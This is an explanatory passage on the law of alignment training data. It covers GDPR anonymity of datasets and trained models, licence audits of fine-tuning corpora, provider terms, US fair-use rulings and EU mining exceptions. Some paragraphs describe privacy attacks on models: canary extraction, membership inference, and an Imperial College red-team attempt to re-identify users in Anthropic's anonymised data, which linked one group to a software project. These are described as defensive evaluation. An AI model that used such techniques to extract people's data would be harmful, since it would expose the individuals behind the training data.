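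A promise not to identify anyone has much less effect. The EDPB says that a contractual ban does not count as a legal prohibition and should only supplement technical protection. Dataset terms that forbid re-identification are still worth having, but they do not make an identifiable file anonymous. If even one person in a dataset is identifiable, the whole dataset also counts as personal data, unless its owner handles the anonymous part separately. On that basis, the Interviewer transcripts seem unlikely to be anonymous.

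The EDPB expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of identifying people, and recommends that organisations reassess their data periodically. It also tells them not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people are still identifiable. Companies that promise to publish only de-identified interviews may therefore need to remove more than names and email addresses.

The EU's pending reform package, the Digital Omnibus, could still change the law. The EDPB and the Supervisor objected to the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, and White reports that the member states rejected it and added an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had yet to settle its position, and noyb's *Ranking* counted more than a thousand privacy amendments for it to consider. Until the institutions agree on a text, the current definition applies as the court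 interpreted it.

### When a trained model counts as anonymous

A model may contain personal data even though it has no rows. In December 2024 the EDPB rejected the claim that models never contain personal data, in the same Opinion 28/2024 that deals with legitimate interests. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued something close to that claim in July, on the ground that a language model stores fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them.

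Under that opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody could extract their personal data directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that queries could produce it, whether or not the user was looking for it. Regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. A model designed to supply information about particular people in its training data cannot count as anonymous.

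Developers can support a claim of anonymity by showing how they selected and cleaned the data, whether they used differential privacy in training, and how well the model withstood attacks. In one common test, they plant invented secrets in the training data, such as a false phone number, and check whether the trained model completes them. In another, they try to work out whether a particular person's text was in the training set. That fact alone can reveal something private about the person, for instance if the whole set came from a support group for gamblers.

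Passing these tests is evidence only about the attacks the testers tried. Fine-tuning needs particular care because developers often train repeatedly on a few examples, which makes the model more likely to memorise them. A laboratory would be unwise to assume that a model fine-tuned on 125 interviews is anonymous just because its general model passed.

If a model meets the standard, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, even if the training was unlawful. The GDPR still applies to personal data that people type into the model later, and a regulator can penalise the original training.

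### Sharing results without sharing the records

Publishing only totals, as SubPOP does, is often enough for alignment research, though researchers who receive only percentages can't try a different grouping.

Totals can also expose people. The EDPB gives the example of a company that reports paying its engineers €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that it has six engineers and that five of them, who make up one team, earn €480,000 between them. Subtraction gives the sixth engineer's salary, €70,000. Survey publishers face the same danger if they release one table for all Muslim respondents in a state and another that leaves out those in one county. A minimum group size reduces the danger, but publishers also need to check what the tables reveal together.

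Researchers who need individual records can work under controlled access. The weakest form requires them to open an account and accept terms before downloading a file, after which the owner cannot see how they use it. A secure research environment gives much stronger control. In the UK Data Service's SecureLab, for example, approved researchers analyse sensitive records on the service's own system, and staff check results before they leave it. Researchers can still use the full detail, but applications take time, and people without a university or similar employer may find it hard to get access.

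Outside researchers can also study conversations without reading them. In the pilot described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic worked with teams at Stanford and Oxford, and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance the user wanted, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The system then grouped similar answers, described each group and dropped groups with too few users or conversations. The researchers received the descriptions and counts but no transcripts.

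Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) defines a successful attack on the anonymised data as one that links a person to their use of Claude, reveals something sensitive about a person or small group, or exposes an organisation's private activity. It assumes the attacker has the best available AI models and any information a member of the public could find. A team at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to attack the data, and could have had more credits if needed. The team identified no users, but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project because the group's description had kept some distinctive wording. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy breach, but plans to require more users in each group.

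One team's failure over two weeks is much better evidence than most datasets come with, though it does not prove that nobody could succeed. Li's results suggest that anyone about to publish transcripts should commission a similar attack first. The appendix also describes a leak that minimum sizes cannot prevent. If a table lists 70 of 100 conversations as showing low frustration and 29 as medium, a reader can work out that the remaining one showed high. Anthropic treats this as harmful only if it helps expose someone.

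The privacy protections made the research somewhat harder. Nobody could read the conversations to check Claude's answers, so the groups first tried out their questions on the public WildChat logs. WildChat users chat more casually, and some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic withdrew all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected a problem with the wording. It also warns that if researchers ask Claude for a problem in every conversation, it will find one each time.

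The outside groups also depended on Anthropic, which had picked partners it already knew. Its staff made the final decision on which results to hand over. In each study, the staff altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations, and told the researchers why. The researchers did choose their own questions and could publish unwelcome findings, and Anthropic could object only on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidentiality or accuracy.

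The users had less say than the researchers. METR studied coding conversations from people whose settings let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic does not describe asking them, or the users in the other two studies, whether outsiders could also study their conversations. Anthropic made the users much harder to identify by keeping the transcripts on its own servers, but this was not a substitute for their consent.

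## Checking the licence of a fine-tuning corpus

Anonymising a dataset does not give anyone the right to copy it or the text in it. That right normally comes from a licence, which a fine-tuning corpus usually states in a short label such as "MIT" or "CC BY 4.0". The label shows what somebody was willing to allow, but not whether they had the right to allow it.

### What a licence can cover

A corpus often has several owners. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, give the example of SQuAD, a reading test. Its compilers took paragraphs from several hundred Wikipedia articles and hired workers to write more than 100,000 questions about them. The compilers can license the questions, if the workers transferred their rights, and perhaps the selection and arrangement of the whole. They cannot relicense the paragraphs, which Wikipedia's contributors own and have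 already released under their own licence.

Even the compiler's own copyright claim can be weak. In the United States, copyright protects a compilation only if someone made creative choices in selecting or arranging the contents, so a file of every post on a forum may not qualify. The EU also gives European database makers a separate right that depends on investment rather than creativity.

Some licence labels have no legal basis. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *Don't Trust the Label* that Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label. The compilers had no right to license the books.

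A licence also leaves privacy law untouched, and CC BY 4.0 expressly excludes privacy rights from the permission it grants.

### The common licences and conditions

| Licence | Written for | Commercial use | Main conditions when sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Software | Yes | Keep the copyright notice and licence text |
| Apache 2.0 | Software | Yes | Keep the notices and licence text; mark changed files |
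| ODC-By | Databases | Yes | Credit the database; the licence does not cover individual contents |
| CC BY | Creative works | Yes | Credit the creator and note changes |
| CC BY-SA | Creative works | Yes | As CC BY, and share adaptations under the same licence |
| CC BY-NC | Creative works | No | As CC BY |
| CC BY-ND | Creative works | Yes | As CC BY, and share no adaptations |

A ban on passing on copies usually comes from custom terms, like those of LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection of a million chatbot conversations.

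According to Creative Commons, the non-profit that publishes the CC licences, the attribution, share-alike and no-derivatives conditions apply only when someone shares the work or an adaptation publicly, while the non-commercial condition applies to every use that needs copyright permission. A bank could therefore fine-tune an internal assistant on share-alike data without having to meet any licence conditions, provided it never released the assistant. If it used data under a non-commercial licence, it could be in breach as soon as it copied the file for training.

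Creative Commons suggests that developers who want to avoid any risk credit the dataset with a link, release models trained on share-alike data under the same licence, use non-commercial data only for non-commercial work, and avoid training on no-derivatives data. It warns that this advice probably goes further than the law requires.

None of these licences was designed for model training. To address this, *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (2019) proposed the Montreal Data License, which lists separate permissions for testing a model on the data, doing research, using the trained model internally, selling its output and selling the model itself. These permissions clarify points that "CC BY" leaves open, but most dataset creators still choose a conventional open-source licence.

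### How often the label is wrong

In 2023, Mahari and colleagues ran the best-known audit of dataset licences. Longpre, Mahari and Chen published a journal version, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI*, in 2024. The audit began with alignment data because developers were increasingly relying on it, and covers 44 popular fine-tuning collections containing 1,858 datasets.

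For each dataset, the auditors gathered every licence they could find on GitHub, Hugging Face and the research index Papers with Code, in the accompanying paper and in the collection itself. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data rather than to the code published with it. They recorded its type and its rules on permitted use, attribution and share-alike, taking the strictest rule where a dataset had several licences. They also noted where the text came from and who made the dataset, since some companies avoid data from competitors.

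GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. Tracing the licences reduced this to about 30%. Mahari and colleagues also report that the labels were too permissive for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. They blame contributors who mistook the code's licence for the data's.

Those last percentages include restricted datasets that had no label at all, so they don't show that the sites wrongly labelled a quarter of the datasets as open to commercial use. In the underlying counts, Hugging Face listed 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use, and the auditors agreed about only 176, or 38%. They found no licence for the data in 164 and classed the other 122 as non-commercial or academic-only. Some of those 122 may be classed that way because Mahari and colleagues treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial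 licence, which is open to dispute.

The proportion of restricted data was also rising. Of the datasets from 2023, 61% were limited to non-commercial or academic use, compared with an average of 20% in earlier years. Much of the increase came from datasets generated partly by commercial models.

Researchers disagree about what to do when no licence can be found for a dataset. Mahari and colleagues argue that the creators have imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat the data as commercially usable, depending on the country and how much risk they will accept. Jewitt and colleagues point out that a rights holder who declares no licence keeps full copyright. This second reading is safer, because the lack of a licence does not normally mean that copying is permitted. A developer who wants to use such a dataset should write to its creators.

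Jewitt's group at Queen's University in Canada has since run larger audits that trace licences from datasets to models to software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) covers 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models. In that audit, 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked whether datasets labelled with a permissive software licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD) came with the documents those licences require. They found that 96.5% lacked the full licence text, and they warn that reuse without these documents may fall outside the licence. That is possible, but creators who chose the label themselves would get little sympathy if they sued someone who relied on it. The greater danger is that, without the documents, nobody can tell who owns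 the data or whom to credit.

*Don't Trust the Label* (July 2026) traces 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one link had no declared licence. One popular language model carried an Apache 2.0 label although nine of its 21 declared training datasets had no licence and three were share-alike. Share-alike terms reached the application in 4.7% of the chains that began with them, compared with 95.1% for permissive terms.

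The contrast partly reflects habit, since software developers tend to choose permissive licences regardless of what data a model was trained on. Omitting a share-alike label is also a breach only if the dataset's licence requires models trained on the data to carry one, which is disputed. The study could trace only models whose makers declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. Even so, a user cannot learn a dataset's conditions from the licence label on a model trained on it.

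### Four ways to make a corpus

According to Willison's *Free Dolly*, Databricks recruited 5,000 of its employees to help write Dolly's 15,000 pairs of requests and responses. The dataset's description, quoted by Search Engine Journal, says the company told them not to use generative AI or any web source except Wikipedia. Under US law an employer normally owns what its staff write as part of their jobs, so Databricks had the right to license their text. It chose CC BY-SA 3.0, which suits a dataset containing Wikipedia passages that were already share-alike. But *databricks_dolly_15k*, Hugging Face's copy of the dataset, was labelled CC BY 3.0, so anyone who found that copy first would have missed the share-alike condition.

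**Volunteers.** The OpenAssistant project released conversations written by volunteers under Apache 2.0. No employer owned this writing, so the licence depends on what the volunteers accepted when they joined. It also depends on whether they wrote the text themselves. The computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley note that annotators and platform users put chatbot output into datasets without telling anyone.

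Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") contains about 161,000 conversations in which paid crowdworkers talked to Anthropic's models and chose between two replies. Anthropic released it under the MIT licence, and because the replies came from Anthropic's own models, no outside provider's terms apply. The company advises using the data to train models that score responses, not to train chatbots directly on the conversations, some of which are abusive. This is safety advice, and the MIT licence does not make it binding.

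**Data generated by another company's model.** In 2023, Stanford researchers made the Alpaca dataset by giving an OpenAI model 175 tasks written by people and having it generate 52,000 more, with answers. They released the data under CC BY-NC 4.0 and the code under Apache 2.0 in the same repository, so someone might mistakenly record the code's licence for the data.

OpenAI's own terms may also restrict the use of Alpaca. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users own the output they receive but may not use it "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI's *Business Terms* contain a similar ban but exempt certain models, such as classifiers, that the customer does not distribute. A company might therefore use the output to train an internal spam filter but not a rival chatbot. It is less clear whether a free research model "competes" with OpenAI.

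Other providers have different rules. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five companies and found substantial differences. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has expressly allowed customers to train other models on its output. Anyone planning to generate a corpus should check each provider's terms before choosing a model.

### Whether a model inherits its data's licence

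If a trained model is legally a copy or adaptation of its training data, the data's licence conditions also apply to the model. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) supports this view of US law, describing a model as "most likely a derivative work". A developer who distributes a model trained on share-alike data would then have to release it under the same licence. If the developer instead keeps the model on its own servers and sells access, it has not distributed the model, so the condition does not apply to the model itself.

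*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing training to compression. A compressed file of a novel contains no readable sentences, but it is still a copy because software can restore the text. A model that can reproduce passages from its training data arguably holds them in a comparable way. The paper extends this reasoning to fine-tuning data and to model-written text used to train other models. The theory becomes unworkable when extended that far, because anyone who trained a model on Alpaca would owe something to every author whose writing went into OpenAI's model, and nobody could identify them all.

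Creative Commons' *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (2025) argues that copyright law often permits AI training without a licence, and that the licence's conditions do not apply where it does. It adds that a model may contain protected text it has memorised, but does not become an adaptation of everything it was trained on.

Courts have also differed on whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. Both were first-instance rulings, and they concerned different kinds of model.

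Memorisation is a better test than a general rule that models inherit the licence of their training data, because it ties the owner's claim to material of theirs that is in the model. Fine-tuned models are not automatically exempt under this test, since fine-tuning can itself cause memorisation. Before ignoring a share-alike condition, a developer should at least check whether the model can complete examples from the data.

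The answer matters most to people who download a finished model. A company that trains a model must copy the dataset, and it needs permission or a legal exception for that copying whatever the model's legal status. Mahari and colleagues expect US courts to be less willing to excuse this copying than the copying of novels or news articles, because the company uses the dataset for training, which is what its creators made it for.

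Suppose a university trains a model for research on data licensed only for non-commercial use, then releases the model under Apache 2.0. A company that has never copied the dataset downloads the model and sells a product built on it. If the dataset's licence does not carry over to the model, the non-commercial condition no longer applies, even though no one has clearly broken it. If the licence does carry over, the university could not give the company the permission for commercial use that it appeared to give. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that data owners may still bring claims in such cases, even when the model's own licence is permissive.

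### Whether terms bind someone who never agreed to them

Copyright forbids most copying without permission, and a licence such as CC BY-NC gives permission for non-commercial uses only. A company that never read or agreed to the licence still has no permission to copy the work for commercial use, though a legal exception may apply.

OpenAI's ban on competing models, by contrast, is only a contract term. The Stanford researchers accepted it when they generated Alpaca, but someone who downloads the file has not. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that OpenAI therefore largely cannot enforce the ban against the downloader. To stop someone who never accepted the term, the company would need a property right in the text. But it assigns any rights it has in the output to the user, and machine-written text is largely not copyrightable.

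Henderson and Lemley doubt that the ban would be enforceable even against customers. They compare it to a case in which Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and in 2022 the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that federal copyright law overrode the claim because Genius was trying to use a contract to control copying. A provider that restricts what people do with output it doesn't own is in much the same position. Courts that follow *ProCD*, which enforced a ban on commercial use of an uncopyrightable database, might be more willing to side with the provider.

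Providers also have legal arguments. Mahari and colleagues note that publishing a dataset like Alpaca may itself breach the publisher's contract with the provider, because it foreseeably helps others build rival models. They add that a provider might sue downloaders for unfair competition or misappropriation, even without a contract. Henderson and Lemley accept that a provider may have a claim against a customer who works with an outsider to get round the terms. A start-up that paid a contractor to generate 50,000 answers to avoid accepting the terms itself would struggle to argue that it was an unconnected third party.

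Henderson and Lemley have the stronger argument about independent downloaders. They report that, by early 2025, providers had suspended some accounts but none had sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms. Their reasoning also weakens Alpaca's non-commercial licence, at least in the United States. If nobody owns the text the model wrote, Stanford can license little beyond the 175 human-written tasks and any creative choices in the selection. A company could still spend far more defending that argument in court than replacing the data.

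### Working out what a mixture allows

Suppose a company in Bristol wants to sell a customer-service chatbot and plans to fine-tune it on four invented datasets:

- **Staff set:** 12,000 answers by a software firm's employees, with some Wikipedia passages, under CC BY-SA 4.0
- **Volunteer set:** 10,000 conversations, under Apache 2.0
- **Ratings set:** 40,000 comparisons by paid annotators, under MIT
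- **Synthetic set:** 50,000 answers generated by a commercial chatbot, under CC BY-NC 4.0

The company first traces each licence label back to the dataset's creators. It had downloaded the staff set from a copy labelled CC BY 4.0, but the original page lists a share-alike condition that the copy's label omits.

The company then checks whether the creators had the right to grant those licences. The Wikipedia passages were already under a share-alike licence, the volunteers agreed to Apache 2.0 when they signed up, and the annotators' contracts transferred their rights. The synthetic set was generated by a chatbot whose provider bans using its output to train competing models. The set's makers agreed to that ban, but the company did not. If the company has its own account with the provider, though, its lawyers should check how broadly those terms define "output". The company must also search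 the conversations for personal data, which no licence covers.

The company then lists its possible uses of the corpus and finds the strictest condition for each. The table is based on the cautious assumption that a model inherits share-alike and non-commercial terms.

| Use | All four sets | Without the synthetic set | Without the synthetic and staff sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the data | Yes, as separate files under their own licences | Yes, with share-alike on the staff set | Yes, with notices |
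| Sell access to the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publish the model | No | Yes, under CC BY-SA 4.0 | Yes, under a licence of its choice, with notices |

If the company uses all four sets, it cannot sell access, because copying the synthetic set to build a product is commercial use. It also cannot publish the model under any single licence, because the staff set would require one that allows commercial use and the synthetic set would require one that forbids it. The company can avoid this conflict for the data only by keeping the sets in separate files and not merging them into one adapted work.

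Removing the synthetic set takes out 45% of the examples but makes the product lawful to sell. The licence applies whatever the size of the set, so 500 non-commercial answers would have blocked the sale as surely as 50,000. The company could ask the set's makers for a commercial licence, but the makers cannot waive the provider's ban. It would do better to generate new answers with a model whose terms allow this use.

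If the company believes that models do not inherit the licences of their training data, it can publish the model under any licence, even with the staff set included. It still cannot use the synthetic set on that basis, because the non-commercial condition applies to the company's copying of the data. To use that set, it would have to rely on a copyright exception or argue that nobody owns the text.

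The model that the company fine-tunes has a licence too. If that licence forbids certain uses, the company cannot release the result under CC BY-SA 4.0, which does not allow added restrictions. The company should settle these licensing questions before training begins, because dropping the synthetic set afterwards would mean fine-tuning the original model again.

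## Taking text from the web under copyright law and site terms

Most text on the web has no licence that mentions AI training. Alignment researchers want it because forums give them people's judgements of one another's answers for free. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues released in 2023, contains 385,000 comparisons between Reddit comments that their writers had not licensed for this use. The compilers treated one comment as better than another if it was posted later and still collected more votes.

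Without a licence, a team needs a legal exception for every copy it makes while downloading, cleaning and training on copyrighted web text. In the United States, that exception is normally fair use, which a court assesses after the copying has happened. EU law has narrower exceptions, but researchers can check most of the conditions beforehand. A website's terms may also restrict copying.

### The four factors of fair use

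Under section 107 of the US Copyright Act, courts weigh four factors:

- **Purpose and character of the use.** Commercial use counts against the copier. A "transformative" use, one with a new purpose or character, counts in the copier's favour.
- **Nature of the work.** Copyright protects a novel more strongly than a table of facts, and unpublished work more strongly than published work.
- **Amount used.** Courts compare what the copier took with what the purpose required.
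- **Effect on the market.** This covers lost sales of the work and lost fees in licensing markets that exist or are likely to develop.

Courts have no formula for combining the fair use factors, and the copier has to show that the use was fair. Copying for research is not automatically fair use. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), scientists at the oil company had photocopied journal articles for their own files. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that this was not fair use, partly because the company could have bought a licence through a clearing house.

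Under the reasoning in *Texaco*, if AI companies start paying for training data, a licensing market exists, and every developer who doesn't pay can be accused of harming it. Critics call this circular, because copyright owners lose a fee only if the law already entitled them to one. Judges have disagreed about how far to accept the argument.

### The rulings on books

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other in favour of AI companies on the training of language models, but for different reasons.

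In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train Claude. Judge William Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair use. He held that buying and scanning printed books was also fair use, but that downloading more than seven million books from pirate libraries and keeping them in a permanent collection was not. The ruling does not cover Claude reproducing books for users, because the authors did not allege that it had done so.

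In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, but wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. He was concerned about market dilution, in which a model floods the market with cheap competing books, even if it copies no sentences from the originals. The plaintiffs lost because they produced almost no evidence of this harm. Judge Alsup had dismissed the same concern, likening it to a complaint that teaching children to write well would create more competing authors. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one model can write far more than a classroom of children. Neither judge accepted lost licence fees for training as a relevant harm.

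Dilution is a weak argument against most alignment research. A model trained on forum posts to judge quarrels does not reduce sales of those posts, because their writers weren't selling them. It could reduce visits to the forum, but that mainly harms the site, which usually doesn't own the posts.

Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated books, and settled for $1.5 billion. The deal covers about 480,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each before lawyers' fees, and requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. The authors released only claims about past conduct, so the settlement does not license future training or protect Anthropic from claims over what its models write. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. That is misleading,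 because Alsup had already found the training lawful and the remaining dispute was about piracy.

The files Anthropic had downloaded in the case included Books3, a pirated collection that once circulated under an MIT label. A research team that obtains text from a pirate library may be liable for that copy even if a court would have excused the training.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters' win against Ross Intelligence in a lawsuit over AI training. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes the ruling as the first of its kind by a US appeals court. Ross, a start-up, had built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points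 of law in a court's opinion.

Ross's training data looked a lot like alignment data. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, describes about 25,000 memos that Ross commissioned from a contractor. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from judicial opinions, which its writers graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers drew many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The lower court found that the writers had copied 2,243 headnotes so closely that no reasonable jury could deny the copying. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that it was responsible for its contractor's copying.

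The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) goes through the court's reasoning on each factor. Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only in training and had never shown them to customers. The court accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, but both companies were using the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". The nature of the headnotes, which were published and largely factual, slightly favoured Ross. Ross had copied less than a tenth of one per cent of Westlaw's headnotes, but it had needed none of them, because it could have written its questions from ten million free judicial opinions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. Ross had also tried to get into Westlaw with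 other people's credentials, which the court said counted against Ross if good faith matters at all.

The fourth factor favoured Thomson Reuters, but accounts of why conflict. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Thomson Reuters had argued that Ross's product harmed it in three ways: it replaced Westlaw, ended Thomson Reuters' exclusive use of the headnotes to train its own tools, and damaged a potential market in licences for training data. The lower court had accepted the third. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) quotes the court's statement that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough". Mills reports that the Third Circuit went further and ruled that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging.

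The court probably did not adopt so broad a rule. Brinsa attributes the finding of market harm to Ross building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. Montgomery-Reeves's summary of the decision also relies on direct competition and a highly similar purpose, and does not mention licences. Neither account gives a researcher grounds to assume that the existence of data deals elsewhere makes all unlicensed training unlawful, or that the Third Circuit has rejected the licensing argument as the California judges did.

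The court also stressed that Ross's system was not generative. It only returned passages from existing opinions. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers nonetheless expect other courts to test the reasoning almost immediately.

The best-known advocacy groups on either side read the decision very differently. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, states his conclusion in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The worry is reasonable in one respect, because the court judged training by the purpose of the finished product, a method that could apply equally well to a chatbot.

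Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for misapplying merger and doing a disservice to fair use. Under the merger rule, copyright does not protect an expression if the underlying idea can be expressed in only a few ways, since owning the words would then mean owning the idea. The rule could plausibly cover a short, accurate statement of a legal rule. Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work widely read, had warned in an earlier brief that the lower court's reasoning "could inhibit countless legitimate activities", as Practice Source's *ROSS is Boss Says Amicus Filing* reports.

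The Copyright Alliance's reading of the fair-use analysis is the better one, but it matters most to companies that copy a competitor's material in order to compete with them. A team that used a competitor's annotation guidelines and graded examples to train a competing annotation tool would be in much the same position as Ross, unlike a team that used old film reviews to train a model to summarise medical advice.

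The decision binds federal trial courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. The two California rulings bind no other judge. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) described the question as still unsettled on 5 November. Plaintiffs continue to file new cases. Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October, and according to Mills they also allege that the company bypassed technical protections.

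### What EU law allows

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which means analysing digital material automatically to find patterns or other information. Both require lawful access to the material. Text that anyone can read on an open website normally meets this requirement, but text from a pirate library does not.

Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine material for scientific research. They may keep the copies, stored securely, for uses such as checking their results later. Copyright owners cannot opt out, and a contract term that forbids such mining is unenforceable. A research organisation must either be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a state-recognised public-interest mission. It doesn't qualify if a company controls it and gets preferential access to its results.

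Article 4 lets anyone mine text and data for any purpose, including commercial use, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. But it does not apply if the copyright owner has expressly reserved the right. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable.

German courts have applied the exceptions to a dataset builder. While building a large public list of image links and descriptions, the non-profit LAION downloaded a photograph to check that it matched its caption, and the photographer sued. In 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court held that the research exception covered the download, even though companies could later use the dataset. The Higher Regional Court upheld the result in December 2025. It also held that the general exception applied, because the picture agency's ban on bots was written in ordinary English, which did not count as machine-readable when LAION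 made the copy in 2021. That reasoning may not protect companies today, since a language model can read a website's terms.

Both exceptions cover copying for analysis, not publication, so a lab that lawfully mines a forum cannot rely on them to post the forum's text on Hugging Face. They also may not cover everything a model stores. The Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics and held that the mining exception did not excuse those copies.

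The EU's AI Act also requires companies that supply general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training content. According to PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026), the Commission's template for this summary covers data sources, types of data and processing methods. For scraped text, the provider lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, though small companies can list fewer. The summary doesn't identify individual works, so a forum's owner may learn that a company scraped the site, but a member can't learn whether it took her post.

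The duty applies to models placed on the market since August 2025 and, from August 2027, to older ones. Most alignment teams will never have to write such a summary, because under the Commission's guidelines someone who modifies another company's model normally counts as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Fine-tuning on a few thousand posts uses a tiny fraction of that. California has required developers to disclose similar information since January 2026.

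### What robots.txt can and cannot do

Website owners who object to crawling mostly say so in robots.txt, a small text file that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. An owner can ask a particular crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, to fetch nothing while still allowing a search engine's crawler. The crawler reads the file first, and its operator decides whether it complies.

A robots.txt file does not block crawlers. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had circumvented a technical protection by ignoring robots.txt. He compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. In Europe robots.txt can have much more legal force, because it is the most common way to make a machine-readable reservation of rights under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive.

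The format also identifies crawlers by name and has no standard way to allow research but forbid commercial training. A site owner who wants to stop AI companies may therefore also block Common Crawl, which many university researchers depend on.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the robots.txt files and terms of about 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used training datasets. In a single year, from 2023 to 2024, robots.txt restrictions came to cover at least 5% of all the text in C4, one of the three datasets, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Sites' written terms restricted crawling for 45% of C4. The terms often conflicted with the robots.txt file, so a crawler that followed the file could still breach the terms.

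These figures describe what the sites allowed in 2024, not what they allowed when Common Crawl first copied their text. Old copies of C4 still contain that text, so the restrictions most affect newcomers and anyone who needs recent text.

In *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), Nicolas Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to about 60% in May 2025. Only 9.1% of misinformation sites blocked any. A researcher who respects every block may therefore collect less text, and of lower quality. Since July 2025 the internet company Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, has also blocked AI crawlers by default for new customers.

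Compliance with robots.txt has meanwhile fallen. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms, reported that AI bots ignored robots.txt in about 13% of requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. TollBit has an interest in publicising the problem, and some of those bots were fetching pages to answer users' questions, not to collect training data.

### Reddit's suits and the limits of site terms

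Reddit users keep the copyright in their posts and give the company a non-exclusive licence, so Reddit normally cannot sue for infringement. It can still object to scraping under its terms, and it has a commercial reason to do so because Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay about $60 million a year for access to Reddit's data.

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025 for breach of its user agreement, unjust enrichment, interference with its servers, interference with its contracts and unfair competition. It made no copyright claim. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had stopped them. Anthropic disputes the claims.

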